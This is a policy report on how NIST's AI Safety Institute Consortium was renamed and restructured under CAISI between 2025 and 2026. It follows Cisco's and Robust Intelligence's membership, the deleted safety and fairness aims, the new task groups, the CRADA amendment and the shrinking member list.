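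Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit then working with the institute, told WIRED that the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House, and that it was no surprise that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". WIRED could not confirm White House involvement, but NIST had just lost dozens of employees to the administration's cuts, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The consortium continued, and held its workshop on monitoring AI systems that spring.

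The deletions included fairness, one of six values Cisco had pledged in its launch post to work on with NIST and other members. Cisco could still pursue fairness in its own products, but NIST no longer listed it among the skills it wanted from members. Whether Cisco accepted the March 2025 text or asked for changes is not public.

### The institute becomes CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example of a standard that had limited anyone, and NIST's AI guidance was voluntary.

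Lutnick's language suggested a bigger change than CAISI's list of tasks did. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, much as the institute had planned to do in 2024. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign ones, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called this a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". ARI had lobbied Congress to fund the institute and had good reason to stress continuity, but the task list supports Carson's claim as far as testing is concerned.

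Lutnick did not mention the consortium. Two days later NIST updated the consortium's question-and-answer page, where it still used the AISIC name and told organizations that the consortium was not taking new letters of interest. The consortium kept that name for almost another year.

The consortium also remained linked to the renamed institute. In March 2026 slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted the consortium's 290 or more organizations among CAISI's partners. The slides distinguish two kinds of partnership. Memoranda of understanding, including three with leading AI developers, give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. Research agreements, including the consortium's CRADA, can give it private benchmarks and companies' own data on how AI is spreading. Cisco's membership falls under research agreements, but the slides do not show that Cisco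 supplied any data.

### The Action Plan and the new name

The White House's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, has a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem" and recommends convening the consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The plan used the name "NIST AI Consortium" ten months before NIST officially did.

Much of the plan's wording was old. Its phrase "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" was almost the same as one that members had used in 2024. But the purpose had changed from a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI", as described on the consortium's earlier question-and-answer page, to one that would "promote the development of AI".

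NIST made the change on 29 May 2026. Its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said NIST wanted to expand its measurement work by drawing on "the broader community's interests and capabilities", and to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations". In the same announcement, NIST said the group would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. Burkhardt's reasons explain why NIST wanted more members, but not why it removed "safety" from the name. FedScoop saw the new name as part of the administration's wider move away from safety.

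The vocabulary changed again in September, when Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" or "SI" instead of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By 20 October NIST had rewritten the consortium's application page, which now invites organizations to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". The word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but here it is only the new official term for AI. The form on the same page still asks what "AI expertise" an applicant will bring. Cisco's listing in a consortium on super intelligence is therefore not evidence that it has taken up a new field of research.

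The page also shows that NIST has not restored what it deleted in March 2025. NIST listed seventeen areas of expertise in 2023 and now lists eleven, none of which is safety, fairness or responsible AI. The list also no longer includes red-teaming, though it does include testing and security vulnerabilities.

### From five working groups to six task groups

Six task groups now do the consortium's work. NIST presents only one of them, on chemical and biological security, as a restart of an earlier group. The other matches in this table are by subject:

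| AISIC working group | Closest task group since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks and Validity, which supports a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts |
| Synthetic content | None |
| Capability evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods; Chemical and Biological Security |
| Red-teaming | None of its own; the BENGAL group covers susceptibility to attack |
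| Safety and security | None of its own; BENGAL and Chemical and Biological Security each cover a part |

Evaluation is the main part of the consortium's earlier work that continues. The evaluation methods group will collect gaps, barriers and open questions from many kinds of organization, much as the consortium did in its 2025 workshop on monitoring. The group on risks and validity will help with ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST program that gives organizations resources for evaluating their own systems.

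Synthetic content is the clearest loss from the consortium's work, and its removal fits the March 2025 cuts. NIST still runs public tests of deepfake detection outside the consortium, and the subject could return to the consortium too. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a short digest of NIST's formal notice, lists authenticating digital content among the areas the consortium may work on, along with cybersecurity, healthcare and energy. The digest may not be fully reliable, because it also describes joining as free, whereas the original template set a $1,000 annual fee.

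Two of the new groups will work toward technical standards. One will prepare "zero drafts" on how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A zero draft is an early but thorough version of a standard, which NIST gives to the private organizations that write the official one. The other group will produce documentation cards, templates for describing a dataset, model, system or test. Both groups build on existing NIST projects. By March 2026, NIST had released outlines of zero drafts on testing and on documenting datasets and models. A company like Cisco has a practical reason to join this work, because customers may later ask suppliers to meet the finished standards.

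BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, is a joint effort with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Under the Action Plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, yet the consortium now has a group that works on misinformation and has "bias" in its name. BENGAL is meant to let intelligence analysts rely on large language models, whereas the aim Smith defends is to make sure that AI treats the public fairly.

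Safety is therefore no longer the organizing idea, but several safety problems remain on the agenda. BENGAL's work on attacks and leaks is closest to what Robust Intelligence used to sell. NIST does not name members in its descriptions of the six groups, so they do not show whether Cisco joined any of them.

### Signing the amendment

Existing members did not have to apply again, but they were expected to sign an amendment to their CRADA. NIST (2026) wrote in its formal notice that members "may be asked to sign", but in its press release that they "must". The press release is closer to how things worked, because NIST sent a draft to every original member with an active agreement, and the 2023 terms let NIST end the agreement of a member that does not sign.

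In July 2026 NIST explained the steps:

1. **Find the draft.** NIST emailed it from its agreements office. A member that had not received it was to check its inboxes and then write to that office, with a copy to the consortium's staff.
2. **Correct the names.** If the draft had the wrong organization name or principal investigator, the member had to ask for a new one. NIST told members not to sign a draft with an outdated investigator.
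3. **Document any corporate change.** A member with a new name had to say whether it had kept the same official identification number, had gone through a merger or acquisition that brought a new one, or was in some other situation. For a merger, NIST wanted a press release or legal notice.
4. **Get an authorized signature.** The signer needed the legal power to bind the organization. The principal investigator could sign only with that power.
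5. **Update the rest of the team.** These changes went into a separate amendment, which NIST would issue after the current round.

None of this is hard for a large company, but it could easily go wrong if the original contact had left. More than two years had passed since the launch, and NIST's advice to check "all relevant inboxes" suggests that some drafts had not reached the right people.

NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". In its May notice, it had called the research "ongoing", so work had probably continued at a low level or in only a few groups. If so, Cisco may have had little to do as a member for much of the previous year.

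### Cisco and Robust Intelligence on the current list

The steps should have been routine for Cisco itself, since its name had not changed since 2024. It only had to check its principal investigator and find someone to sign. Robust Intelligence's separate agreement was more complicated, because Cisco had to either explain the acquisition to NIST or let that agreement end.

The current member list, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, includes "Cisco Systems, Inc." but not Robust Intelligence. NIST notes some corporate changes in the list, such as Danaher's former name, DH Diagnostics, but includes no such note about Robust Intelligence in Cisco's entry.

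An acquisition does not automatically end a separate membership. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, each have an entry. Cisco may have folded Robust Intelligence's membership into its own, or one of the companies may have let it lapse. The list does not show which happened, or when. Either way, former Robust Intelligence researchers can now take part for Cisco only if Cisco's agreement names them.

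The list has about 190 entries, roughly 100 fewer than the number of members NIST reported in March. Only seven of the 22 organizations under the letter A in NIST's original list remain, including Amazon, Anthropic and Apple. Bank of America is no longer on it, nor is BABL AI, whose consultant had praised the 2024 plenary. EleutherAI, Biderman's organization, is also absent.

NIST does not explain the drop. The simplest explanation is that many organizations did not sign the amendment, whether because they objected to it, had lost interest or never saw the email. Protest is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the National Fair Housing Alliance is still a member and the list also includes Black in AI and Queer in AI.

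Cisco has probably signed its amendment, because it appears on a much shorter list that NIST updated well after sending the amendments out. NIST does not state, however, that everyone on the list has signed. Cisco's security rivals CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are also on the list, although Palo Alto Networks was not an original member.

### One permitted statement

The amended agreement also changes what Cisco may say about its membership. It gives members a single text into which they insert their name. In it, the member says it is working with NIST in the consortium on a new measurement science to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The member also says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product, and refers readers to the two formal notices.

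The new text keeps part of the wording approved in 2023, but members said much more than that in 2024. NIST now tells them that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take unspecified "appropriate action" against those who make them. Members may still repost NIST's announcements and publish opinion articles that NIST has cleared.

The rule requires a fixed text with a disclaimer, which makes it harder for companies to borrow NIST's authority, as Cisco did when it described its researchers as co-authors of "the NIST" framework. But it also stops members from sharing harmless facts about their own part in the consortium, which RTI and the LF AI & Data Foundation did under the old terms. Cisco's 2024 endorsement of the consortium's mission would also go beyond the permitted text, although NIST's guidance does not tell members to take down old posts.

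NIST has not promised to fill the gap. Its page for new applicants repeats much of an earlier sentence that promised "open and transparent" work, but omits those words. On the same page, NIST says members will receive the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

A web search found no Cisco statement on CAISI, but it did not separately cover the renaming or the amendment, so Cisco may have commented on either. Cisco did answer CAISI's request for advice on AI agents in early 2026. Yet when it described its work with NIST's Generative AI Program that April, it mentioned neither CAISI nor the consortium. NIST had not yet announced the amendment, so the amendment cannot explain that omission. If Cisco has since signed the amendment, any later silence may simply be compliance with it, and is little evidence of how active the company is as a member.
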